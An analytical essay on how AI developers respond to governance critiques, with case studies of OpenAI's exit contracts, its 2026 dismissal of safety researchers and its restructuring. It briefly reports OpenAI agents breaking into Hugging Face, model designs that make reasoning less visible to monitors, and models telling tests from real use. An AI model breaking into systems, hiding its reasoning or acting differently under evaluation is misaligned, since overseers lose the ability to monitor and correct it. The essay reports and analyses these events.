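# How AI developers respond to external critiques of their governance

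## What counts as a response, and what could explain it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They write many of the rules for their own work, and outsiders regularly object to those rules or to how the companies follow them. The companies' responses vary, even within one company. In 2024, after journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit contracts stopped departing staff from criticising it, the company dropped those terms. In 2025, it subpoenaed nonprofit groups that had criticised its plans to restructure.

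An external critique is a public or formal challenge to how a developer governs itself, made by someone outside its chain of command. This includes challenges from former employees but excludes objections a researcher raises in an internal meeting. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes governing as setting rules for how people should use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes and holding rule-breakers to account. Inside a company, governance consists of the rules, structures and people that determine what the company builds, tests, releases and discloses. For example, a complaint that nobody had the authority to delay a chatbot is about governance, while a complaint that the chatbot gives bad medical advice is about the product.

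### What critics read, and what they can do

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing severe risks from its models and deciding what safeguards they need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the concept in 2023 and that twelve developers have since published one. The frameworks consist mostly of if-then promises. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in the *International AI Safety Report*: if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, restricts access and monitors use. They also note that the frameworks rarely contain explicit numerical risk limits like those used in aviation and nuclear power, and that outsiders have done little to check whether companies comply.

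A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that is released with the model. Some commenters on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited these cards, among other voluntary steps, as evidence that AI companies cooperate more on safety than tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. That may be true, but a company can withhold anything it isn't required to publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits that freedom by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

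A critic without inside access can compare what a developer promised in its framework with what it reports in its system card. Critics differ in what they can do about a mismatch. Journalists, watchdog groups and former employees can publicize it. Raters can publish scores that let readers compare developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for instance, gave Anthropic's framework 50% for telling the public how its governance is structured and 90% for its commitments to share information with peers and governments. Legislators can pass a new law. Regulators and litigants can use subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, and a judge can order a company to do something or stop doing it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds the big investors, with trillions in exposure to frontier AI, and the hospitals, banks and insurers that deploy the models. Either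 group could attach conditions to the money it invests or spends.

Hardly any of these critics can see how a company works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties verify developers' safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Without that access, outsiders can easily check a company's text but struggle to check its practice, which affects nearly every response a company might choose.

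### Six responses

Suppose a watchdog reports that a company has released a model without the system card that its own policy promises. The company has six kinds of response open to it, and can combine them:

- *Silence*: it makes no comment and waits.
- *Dispute*: a spokesperson says the release was an experiment, so the promise did not apply.
- *Disclosure*: it publishes the missing card.
- *Revised text*: it edits the policy so that only "major" releases need a card.
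- *Changed practice*: it holds back its next model until the card is ready.
- *Counter-pressure*: it raises the critic's costs, for example by demanding the watchdog's emails through a subpoena, dismissing an employee who talked, or funding the critic's political opponents.

Christine Oliver drew up a similar list for organisations in general in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991). Her five classes, from passive to actively resistant, are acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. Changed practice is acquiescence, silence is usually avoidance, and dispute is defiance. Counter-pressure falls into two classes, because she counts attacking the critic as defiance and trying to influence whoever sets the standards as manipulation. Revised text is harder to classify, because it can be an honest compromise or a way of avoiding the demand, and readers can't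 tell which from the wording alone.

Oliver also predicted that organisations give way more readily when they expect to gain from conforming and when they depend on whoever is pressing them, and less readily when different parties want incompatible things. Frontier developers are a fair example of the last condition, because investors who want faster releases and safety groups who want slower ones press the same managers. Dependence might also help to explain why a company would yield over its staff's contracts but fight a small nonprofit, since it needs its staff.

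### Five explanations

Commercial incentive is the effect of a response on revenue, funding, release dates and position against rivals. It often discourages change. The commentary *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that a company that pauses or slows down loses ground to competitors that don't, and that the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the money at stake. But commercial incentive can also encourage change, for example if a bank refuses to buy a model that has no system card.

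Liability exposure is the expected cost of lawsuits, fines and court orders, including the risk that an opponent uses the company's admission as evidence. Reputational concern covers the expected loss of trust among customers, staff, investors and officials, apart from any legal penalty.

Technical capability is whether the developer can do what the critic asks, given its tools, its staff and the state of the science. Some demands are more than any developer can meet. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a developer that promises to rule out a dangerous capability before release may be promising something current tests cannot deliver. Other demands are harder for some developers than for others. Ball points out that a developer that lets anyone download its model often cannot monitor how people use it, while a company that runs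 the model on its own servers can.

A developer may change because it comes to agree with the critic. Companies tend to prefer this explanation, and the people who run them do sometimes change their minds. But agreement is the hardest cause to observe, because a company that changed under pressure has good reason to claim it was persuaded.

### A simple decision rule

The first four explanations fit into one rule. A company changes its practice when it is able to, and when

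*L* + *R* > *M* + *D* + *P*

*L* is the expected legal loss that the change avoids. It equals the chance of a successful claim times the claim's cost if the company does nothing, minus the same product if the company changes. *R* is the loss of trust avoided, calculated the same way and expressed in money (cancelled contracts, resignations, more expensive fundraising). The costs are *M*, the direct expense of the change; *D*, the income lost to delay; and *P*, the value of the position lost to rivals.

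In a hypothetical case, a critic wants a developer to hold its next model for three weeks and finish the system card. The company's lawyers estimate a 4% chance of a $200 million claim if it refuses, an expected loss of $8 million. Finishing the card would cut the chance to 1% and the expected loss to $2 million, so *L* is $6 million. The sales team estimates a 10% chance of losing a $50 million customer over the affair if the company refuses and a 2% chance if it waits, so *R* is $4 million. Complying would cost $12 million: $1 million to prepare the card, $6 million in lost sales over the three weeks, and $5 million in customers lost to a rival that launches in the meantime. That exceeds the $10 million the company would save in expected losses, so it releases on schedule.

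If the rival is delayed by a month, the cost of the lost position falls to $1 million and the total cost to $8 million. The company then waits for its card, even though the critic's argument is no better or worse than before.

Agreement sits outside this sum. It shows most clearly when a company changes although the sum comes out negative. (A critic may also persuade a company that its legal risk is larger than it had thought. That is agreement about a fact, and the company is still acting out of self-interest.)

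A serious weakness of the rule is that it compares change only with doing nothing. The same company could instead edit its policy so that this model needs no card. Suppose the edit costs $0.2 million in staff time, avoids $3 million of legal loss because there is no longer a promise to break, and avoids $2 million of lost trust because most people don't read the new version closely. Editing then nets $4.8 million, while waiting for the card nets only $2 million even with the rival's slip, so the company edits the policy.

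### Why text moves more easily than practice

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation changes a published policy but not the practice it describes. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that schools, hospitals and firms adopt formal structures that have little to do with their daily work because those structures give them legitimacy. An organisation with the expected offices, programmes and procedures gains support and resources whether or not they make it more effective. Following the formal rules strictly would often interfere with the work, so the organisation lets its practice diverge from them and keeps inspection light or ceremonial, because a real inspection would expose the gap.

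Two parts of Meyer and Rowan's argument apply well to AI. First, they expected decoupling where outsiders find the output hard to judge. They contrasted a car, which customers and governments can inspect, with a high school graduate. Judging a model's safety is more like judging the graduate. Second, they insisted that the confidence staff display is "in no way fraudulent". People inside a decoupled organisation may believe in the policy and work hard to make things work informally. A gap between framework and practice is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

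Meyer and Rowan's theory fits AI developers less well in other respects. The organizations in their best examples survive almost entirely on legitimacy, while AI developers also have to sell products, and a buyer can check whether a model writes working code. Decoupling should therefore be most common in governance promises that no customer tests. It should also be less common when someone can inspect what a developer does. If an auditor would notice that only the text had changed, the edit in the example might save $1 million instead of $5 million, and waiting for the card would become the better choice.

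### Liability cuts both ways

Legal risk seems to give developers a reason to fix problems. Under negligence law, a developer is liable for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, so fixing a problem reduces both the chance of harm and the chance of losing in court. Public promises strengthen this incentive. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when companies acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they help establish those standards as the definition of reasonable care.

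A company usually has to write a fault down before it can fix it, and an opposing lawyer can obtain what it wrote. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes common legal advice against documenting dangers, and cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California appeal, as precedent for firms losing cases over risks they had discussed internally. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the same habit in cyber insurance, where companies bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

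In the worked example, suppose the new system card would also reveal that the company knowingly shipped its previous model with a flaw. The chance of a successful claim rises to 5% instead of falling to 1%. The expected legal loss becomes $10 million, compared with $8 million if the company says nothing, so *L* becomes negative. The total benefit drops to $2 million and the company keeps quiet, even with its rival out of the way. It may still repair the flaw in private, in which case an outsider who saw only the silence would draw the wrong conclusion.

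*Catastrophic Liability* is more optimistic, arguing that transparency reduces exposure for responsible developers. Its evidence comes from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and cybersecurity, which have settled rules or customs for disclosure. That probably explains the disagreement. A company that discloses voluntarily gives its opponents material that its rivals keep private, but it would not be singled out if every company had to report. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would legally protect those who disclose. Ball instead proposes protecting developers that pass yearly private audits from lawsuits over misuse by their customers, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

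No real company can estimate the legal term as precisely as the example does. Ball notes that most tort cases (civil claims for injury or loss) end in dismissal or settlement, and the few that reach trial have produced very different awards for similar harms. A general counsel who says "4%" is guessing, and two careful companies' guesses could differ enough that they respond differently to the same critic.

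### What each explanation predicts

To be useful, the explanations should each predict different behaviour. The entries here follow from the definitions, and a single case can differ from them for many reasons.

| Explanation | Speed | Audience | Depth of change | Once attention fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial incentive | Fast if a sale depends on it, slow if it delays a release | Customers, investors | As far as buyers check | Lasts until a rival gains by skipping it |
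| Liability exposure | Follows filings, hearings and the dates laws take effect | Courts, regulators | The letter of the duty, with no admission of fault | Lasts as long as the legal threat |
| Reputational concern | Hours or days, in step with the news | Press, public, staff | The visible parts, mostly text | Lapses quietly |
| Technical capability | Waits for the tool or method, whatever the pressure | Evaluators, other researchers | Partial, with stated limits | Improves as the tools do |
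| Agreement | Variable; may come before the pressure peaks | Own staff first | Reaches similar faults nobody had raised | Holds even when it becomes costly |

Several of these explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. When the people who lose trust in a company are also its paying customers, concern for reputation and concern for revenue would both lead it to concede quickly and publicly. The two are easier to distinguish when the offended group buys nothing, as with academics or the company's own researchers, although a researcher's resignation still costs the company money.

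A company might say "we can't do that yet" whether it lacks the technique or has it but doesn't want to delay a launch. The commercial explanation is more likely if a competitor with similar tools already does what the company says it can't, or if the company finds a way to do it the same week a large customer asks.

Liability and agreement are harder to distinguish, because a legal duty that stays in force can produce the same lasting change as conviction. A useful test is whether the company also follows its new practice where the law does not apply, such as with models too small for the statute to cover or in countries outside its jurisdiction. If it does, that is some evidence of agreement, unless running two sets of procedures would have cost more than running one.

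## OpenAI's exit contracts in 2024 and its dismissal of safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI has twice faced public anger over what its staff may tell outsiders. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down within days. Around the start of October 2026, it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. It did not back down despite an open letter, bad press and a list of questions from Congress.

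The contracts and the dismissals involve different duties. A non-disparagement clause bars criticism, even if everything the critic says is already public, while a confidentiality clause bars disclosure of even flattering information. A company can drop the first and still enforce the second, so the dismissals don't by themselves show that OpenAI went back on what it conceded in 2024.

### The exit contracts

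OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, after they have worked for a set period. Vested equity can exceed years of salary, so threatening to take it from departing employees who won't sign a new contract is much harsher than withholding severance.

At least one person, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had said publicly that he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. He was one of eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left. Another was Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control AI smarter than people and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The contracts became public when an unusual number of departing employees had criticisms of the company.

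Outsiders had reason to want to hear from former employees. In a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the Democratic lawmakers Warren and Trahan recalled that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke up.

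Altman apologised for the exit terms, and OpenAI released former staff from them. That summer a spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Washington Post that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms", as Whistleblower Network News reported. Senators asked the company to go further by promising not to enforce agreements people had already signed and removing any other provision it could use to penalise staff who raised concerns.

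By then whistleblowers had also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial-markets regulator. Their complaint concerned both limits on criticism and whether OpenAI's confidentiality terms could stop employees from taking safety concerns to the authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency. Press Herald (2024) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley took up the matter in August. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, he wrote a letter demanding records of changes to the agreements, employees' requests to make disclosures and any SEC investigation.

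Anthropic released its own former staff from similar terms in July 2024. That October, OpenAI published its policy for employees raising concerns. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared whistleblowing policies in July 2025, OpenAI had published its full policy and had a reporting hotline, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published only fragments of theirs. This was an improvement on early 2024, when, as Transformer noted, an inquiry into Altman's conduct reportedly gave employees no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

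### Why giving way was easy

Under the decision rule from the previous section, the 2024 concession looks like an easy decision. Releasing people from a clause takes some lawyers' time, but it doesn't delay any model and rivals gain little from it.

The loss of trust, on the other hand, fell on people OpenAI needed. Take a recruit with an offer that includes $1 million in equity, who reads the news and puts the chance of someday losing it at 5%. To that recruit the offer is now worth $50,000 less. If 400 recruits reason the same way, the company has to find another $20 million to hire them, or settle for people with fewer options. (These figures are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a long way to change the answer.)

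Reputation and commercial interest both gave OpenAI reason to concede quickly, so the speed of the concession doesn't show which mattered more. Legal risk probably mattered less at first, since the SEC complaint came after OpenAI had already conceded, although its lawyers may have expected something like it.

It is harder to tell whether the companies agreed with their critics. Altman may have apologized because he was ashamed of the terms or because he wanted the story to end. OpenAI's publication of a full policy on raising concerns is somewhat better evidence of agreement, because it went beyond the fault that journalists had exposed. But senators had spent the summer asking about such a policy. Anthropic's motives are also unclear. It acted under much less press attention than OpenAI, which might mean that its leaders thought the critics were right, or that they had seen OpenAI's week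 of bad publicity and wanted to avoid the same.

### How the 2026 dismissals came about

The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety and alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, which Wang co-authored, about the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models produce before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning to catch a model planning something it shouldn't, and the paper urged companies to preserve their ability to do this.

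By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. The fullest account of what followed is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he shared it with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

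Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate how its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak warned that METR would get too little access. METR then contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak communicated with him over OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

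On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

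### The letter and the reply

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committees that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed. Both sides also spoke to reporters.

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI dismissed them | Korbak blames his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models; Balesni calls the stated reason a pretext | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information"; raising concerns had nothing to do with it |
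| Sharing with outside safety groups | They stayed within their jobs and the norms of the time; Balesni removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | No public account of who shared what with whom |
| Signal | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason |
| The Information's story | They were not the source and don't know who was | The statement does not mention it |
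| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |
| Rumour about a board-level memo | Nobody raised it with them, and it rests on a mistake | The statement does not mention it |
| Outside auditors | OpenAI must keep its promise to embed them | It is committed to this and is finalising contracts |
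| Monitoring models' reasoning | Companies should not go ahead with developments that further weaken it | Preserving it needs an industry-wide commitment, "including from OpenAI" |
| Rules for working with outside groups | OpenAI should set them out clearly | The statement does not answer this |

OpenAI says only that its investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It has not identified the information involved, the recipient, the date or the rule broken, or distinguished what Wang did from what the two men did. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. The company did not connect these violations to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

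Korbak remembers a more specific reason for his dismissal. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he was told verbally that it was about how he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Balesni, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), similarly said his exit call was about "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns.

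If both men remember correctly, OpenAI gave them a reason in private that it has avoided giving in public. That could point to a pretext, or managers may have given a short, clumsy version of a longer finding in an unpleasant meeting. Only one side has described those conversations.

The two sides do seem to agree on what should happen in future. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, welcomed this but pointed out that OpenAI would have said it in any case, since no company would announce that it opposes open discussion or no longer cares about monitoring its models.

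The wording of OpenAI's reply partly supports him. The researchers wanted companies to avoid designs that make monitoring harder. OpenAI endorsed an industry-wide commitment and listed its own monitoring research, but did not say what it would do if a rival refused to commit. It also did not address the request for clear rules on outside contact, which would have been easy to grant and was the request most relevant to the dismissals.

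### Why OpenAI stood by its decision

In 2026 OpenAI had much more to lose by backing down. The designs of frontier models are among the most valuable secrets in the industry, and a company that lets each researcher decide what outsiders may see could lose them to competitors. US law also protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If OpenAI believed that the three researchers had mishandled such information, taking them back would have signalled to everyone else that the rules were optional. Commercial interests explain OpenAI's refusal to back down equally well if it mostly wanted to get rid of people who opposed its next design.

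Legal risk explains OpenAI's vagueness about the dismissals better than it explains the dismissals themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that California's attorney general issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in September and sued it on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Two of the dismissed researchers had helped to investigate that attack. A detailed account of why OpenAI stopped trusting them might become an exhibit in that case or in one brought by the researchers, so a careful lawyer would advise saying very little, whether or not the dismissals were fair.

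OpenAI may also have learned from earlier dismissals. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 after an internal investigation, and did not make clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had told him the specific act he was fired for. Zvi argues that this made the company look worse and may have affected how it handled the 2026 case. If it did, OpenAI's silence partly reflects that past embarrassment, and outsiders can infer little from it about the three researchers.

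Concern for reputation doesn't explain the decision well, because it would have led OpenAI to make a concession within days, and OpenAI conceded nothing about the dismissals themselves. Pressure kept building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, calling the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asking him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Reputation does explain the tone of the reply, which expressed sadness, praised the researchers and agreed with nearly everything they recommended, all of which required little of OpenAI.

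The need to hire should have pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction, as it did in 2024. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. But the 2024 threat applied to everyone with equity, whereas most engineers in 2026 had never spoken to METR and could believe that the dismissals didn't concern them. Safety researchers were the most likely to be frightened, and they are a smaller group, though an important one for a company that says it wants outside scrutiny.

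A company needs no scientific advance to write down what staff may share with an outside evaluator. Anthropic did so in October, when it said that its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. OpenAI could adopt the same rule. Korbak would then have known which conversations put his job at risk, and OpenAI would have had a written rule to cite.

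OpenAI does seem to have kept to the terms of its 2024 concession. The three researchers criticised the company by name in the press and on social media within days of leaving. OpenAI disputed their account but never suggested that they had no right to give it.

### Telling retaliation from enforcement

The main question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed a researcher who had done the same things but had never complained. Proof of a breach would not settle this, because an employer can find a real breach by going looking for one, and a critic of the company can also be careless with its secrets.

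Some of the messages have been deleted, so OpenAI can't use them to show what the researchers sent, and the researchers can't use them to show that they sent nothing sensitive. Slack messages, document-access records and the proposal that Balesni shared could provide some of the missing evidence.

The recipient's position matters as much. Greenblatt was an outsider campaigning against certain model designs and, for part of the same summer, a METR contractor reading OpenAI's own logs. Messaging him about the logs could have been part of Korbak's job, while messaging him about an unreleased architecture could have been a serious breach. What he and METR had promised to keep secret also matters. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. If similar terms covered the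 Hugging Face investigation, telling METR too much would have been much less serious than telling a journalist, though it could still have broken OpenAI's rules.

The two sides also disagree about how clear the rules were in August and September. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, while OpenAI calls them "clear". A dated copy of the policy would do much to settle this, as would whatever authorisation Balesni received. If OpenAI wrote or tightened a rule after the conversations, the dismissals would be hard to reconcile with ordinary enforcement.

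The most telling evidence would probably be how OpenAI treated other people. Its investigators questioned more employees than the three. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and OpenAI only warned them, the company would need to explain the difference. A little evidence already favors the company. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the pace of AI development, and nobody has suggested that the company dismissed them en masse. Holding Wang's opinions was evidently not enough to get someone fired. But few of the 394 can have been as close to outside investigators as Korbak was, so the comparison is rough. The House Democrats' letter also mentions two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. It would be useful to know whether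 those two have kept their jobs and their influence.

Some of the facts that attracted the most attention are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI's refusal to give details is one example, since privacy and legal advice can also keep a company with a genuine case silent. If companies with a genuine case stay silent 80% of the time and companies with a pretext do so 95% of the time, someone who began at even odds should move only from 50% to about 54% in favour of a pretext. Documents showing that several uncritical employees did the same things and kept their jobs would be stronger evidence. If that happened in 5% of genuine cases and 40% of pretextual ones, the same person should move from 50% to about 89%. These percentages are guesses, but the documents would still be the stronger evidence even if the guesses were quite wrong.

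The order of events in the leak inquiry could matter just as much. The Information's story gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to investigate, and Greenblatt's contacts were a reasonable place to look if investigators already suspected him. Records showing that investigators reached the three by following access to the leaked material would support that account, while it would be weakened if managers had discussed removing them in emails from before 1 September.

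OpenAI holds most of this evidence. The House Democrats asked it to provide some by 13 November, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. A letter from twenty members cannot compel an answer, though a lawsuit over the dismissals could. The researchers do not appear to have filed one.

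## OpenAI's corporate restructuring and its subpoenas to critics

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue OpenAI, while the twenty House Democrats who questioned its dismissals could only ask for answers. In 2025, OpenAI changed its plan to become a more conventional company until neither attorney general objected. Small nonprofits had criticized the same plan on much the same grounds, and OpenAI's lawyers sent several of them subpoenas.

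### The company under the charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab whose legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2024) puts its cash donations at $137 million. By 2019 the lab estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than it could raise from donors.

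OpenAI's solution was to create a for-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and was legally bound to serve the mission, so it could turn down a profitable product that it thought was unsafe. Investors signed agreements accepting this. The nonprofit would also govern any AGI the company built, and Microsoft, which invested $1 billion soon after the change, had no rights to that technology.

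On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined and investors wanted ordinary equity.

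Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich but separate nonprofit would leave the public benefit corporation free to become a "normal company".

### The legal case against the plan

In April 2025, law professors, economists, AI researchers, nonprofits and ten former OpenAI employees sent the two attorneys general an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025). Its signatories included three Nobel laureates and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit.

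The letter argues that OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI go well for everyone, and that building it is only one way of doing so. Delaware law gives the people who run a charity with a limited purpose a special duty to advance that purpose. The letter cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case, for the principle that an action which clearly threatens the purpose is beyond the charity's legal powers, even if disinterested directors approved it. The signatories argue that control of a leading AI developer was the best tool the nonprofit had, and that no amount of money could buy it back. They compare OpenAI to a nonprofit founded to keep nuclear technology safe that sells control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

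OpenAI could answer that controlling a company does little good if the company can't raise money and falls behind. The letter has two replies. First, OpenAI's success serves the mission only if OpenAI is a better custodian of AGI than its rivals, and nonprofit control was the main thing that set it apart from them. Second, OpenAI had said in a court filing that investors wanted it to simplify its capital structure, and it had complained that the profit caps were unfamiliar to them, but the signatories pointed out that none of this explained why the nonprofit had to give up control.

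The attorneys general had authority because OpenAI was a charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and that OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. California law gives the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets in California, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

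The two attorneys general would have had no such authority over an independent PBC. As a speaker on Lawfare explained, attorneys general can't sue a PBC for striking the wrong balance. Only shareholders can, and they are unlikely to complain that directors favoured them too much. If the attorneys general had let the December plan through, they would therefore have lost most of their power over how OpenAI develops AI.

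### Three versions of the deal

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It attributed the decision to conversations with "civic leaders" and both attorneys general. But ten days later it sent Bonta its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accused a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable purpose and planned changes.

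The final terms followed in October. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out Bonta's conditions, and Jennings attached similar conditions to her statement that she did not object.

| Clause | December 2024 plan | May 2025 revision | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The PBC | The nonprofit | The nonprofit alone appoints PBC directors and can remove them |
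| The PBC's duty | Balance the mission against other interests | Consider both shareholders and the mission | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission |
| Power to halt a release | No provision | No provision | The nonprofit's safety committee has it |
| Separation of the boards | No provision | No provision | The safety committee's chair stays off the PBC board, as does one more director within a year |
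| Investors' returns | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares, no caps | Ordinary shares, no caps |
| The nonprofit's stake | Shares at a "fair valuation" | A large but unstated share | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Governing AGI | No provision | No provision | No special right |
| OpenAI's Charter | No provision | No provision | The PBC publishes it as its principles |
| State oversight | No provision | Talks continue | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice to California of a change of control |

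In the Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by four of the people behind the open letter, including Calvin, called the result contrary to the charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the December plan. The statement was a little hard on that plan in saying that OpenAI had not committed to making the mission the PBC's public benefit, because the December announcement had said that OpenAI planned to do so.

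### What the critics won and lost

The nonprofit kept control in a weaker form. Before the restructuring, its board managed the company; now it appoints the directors who do. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. California's agreement does not rule this out, because it gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them.

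The bigger weakness is the overlap between the two boards. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2026 that they shared all but one member. Directors who are used to thinking as PBC directors are unlikely to overrule the PBC when they act for the nonprofit. The agreement requires yearly training on which duty applies when, which is a small safeguard.

Robert Weissman of the watchdog group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is an overstatement, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023. But he returned within days, so the episode gives little reason to rely on the board.

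The critics gained the most on safety. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC board. But according to California's text, the committee "has and will continue to have" this power, so the officials preserved an existing check that the December plan had put at risk rather than creating a new one. An unpublished board document from September 2024 defines the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell exactly what that authority covers.

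OpenAI's directors must put the mission first only on safety and security matters. In other decisions, such as how to lobby or what to charge, they may weigh shareholders' interests as directors of any other public benefit corporation would.

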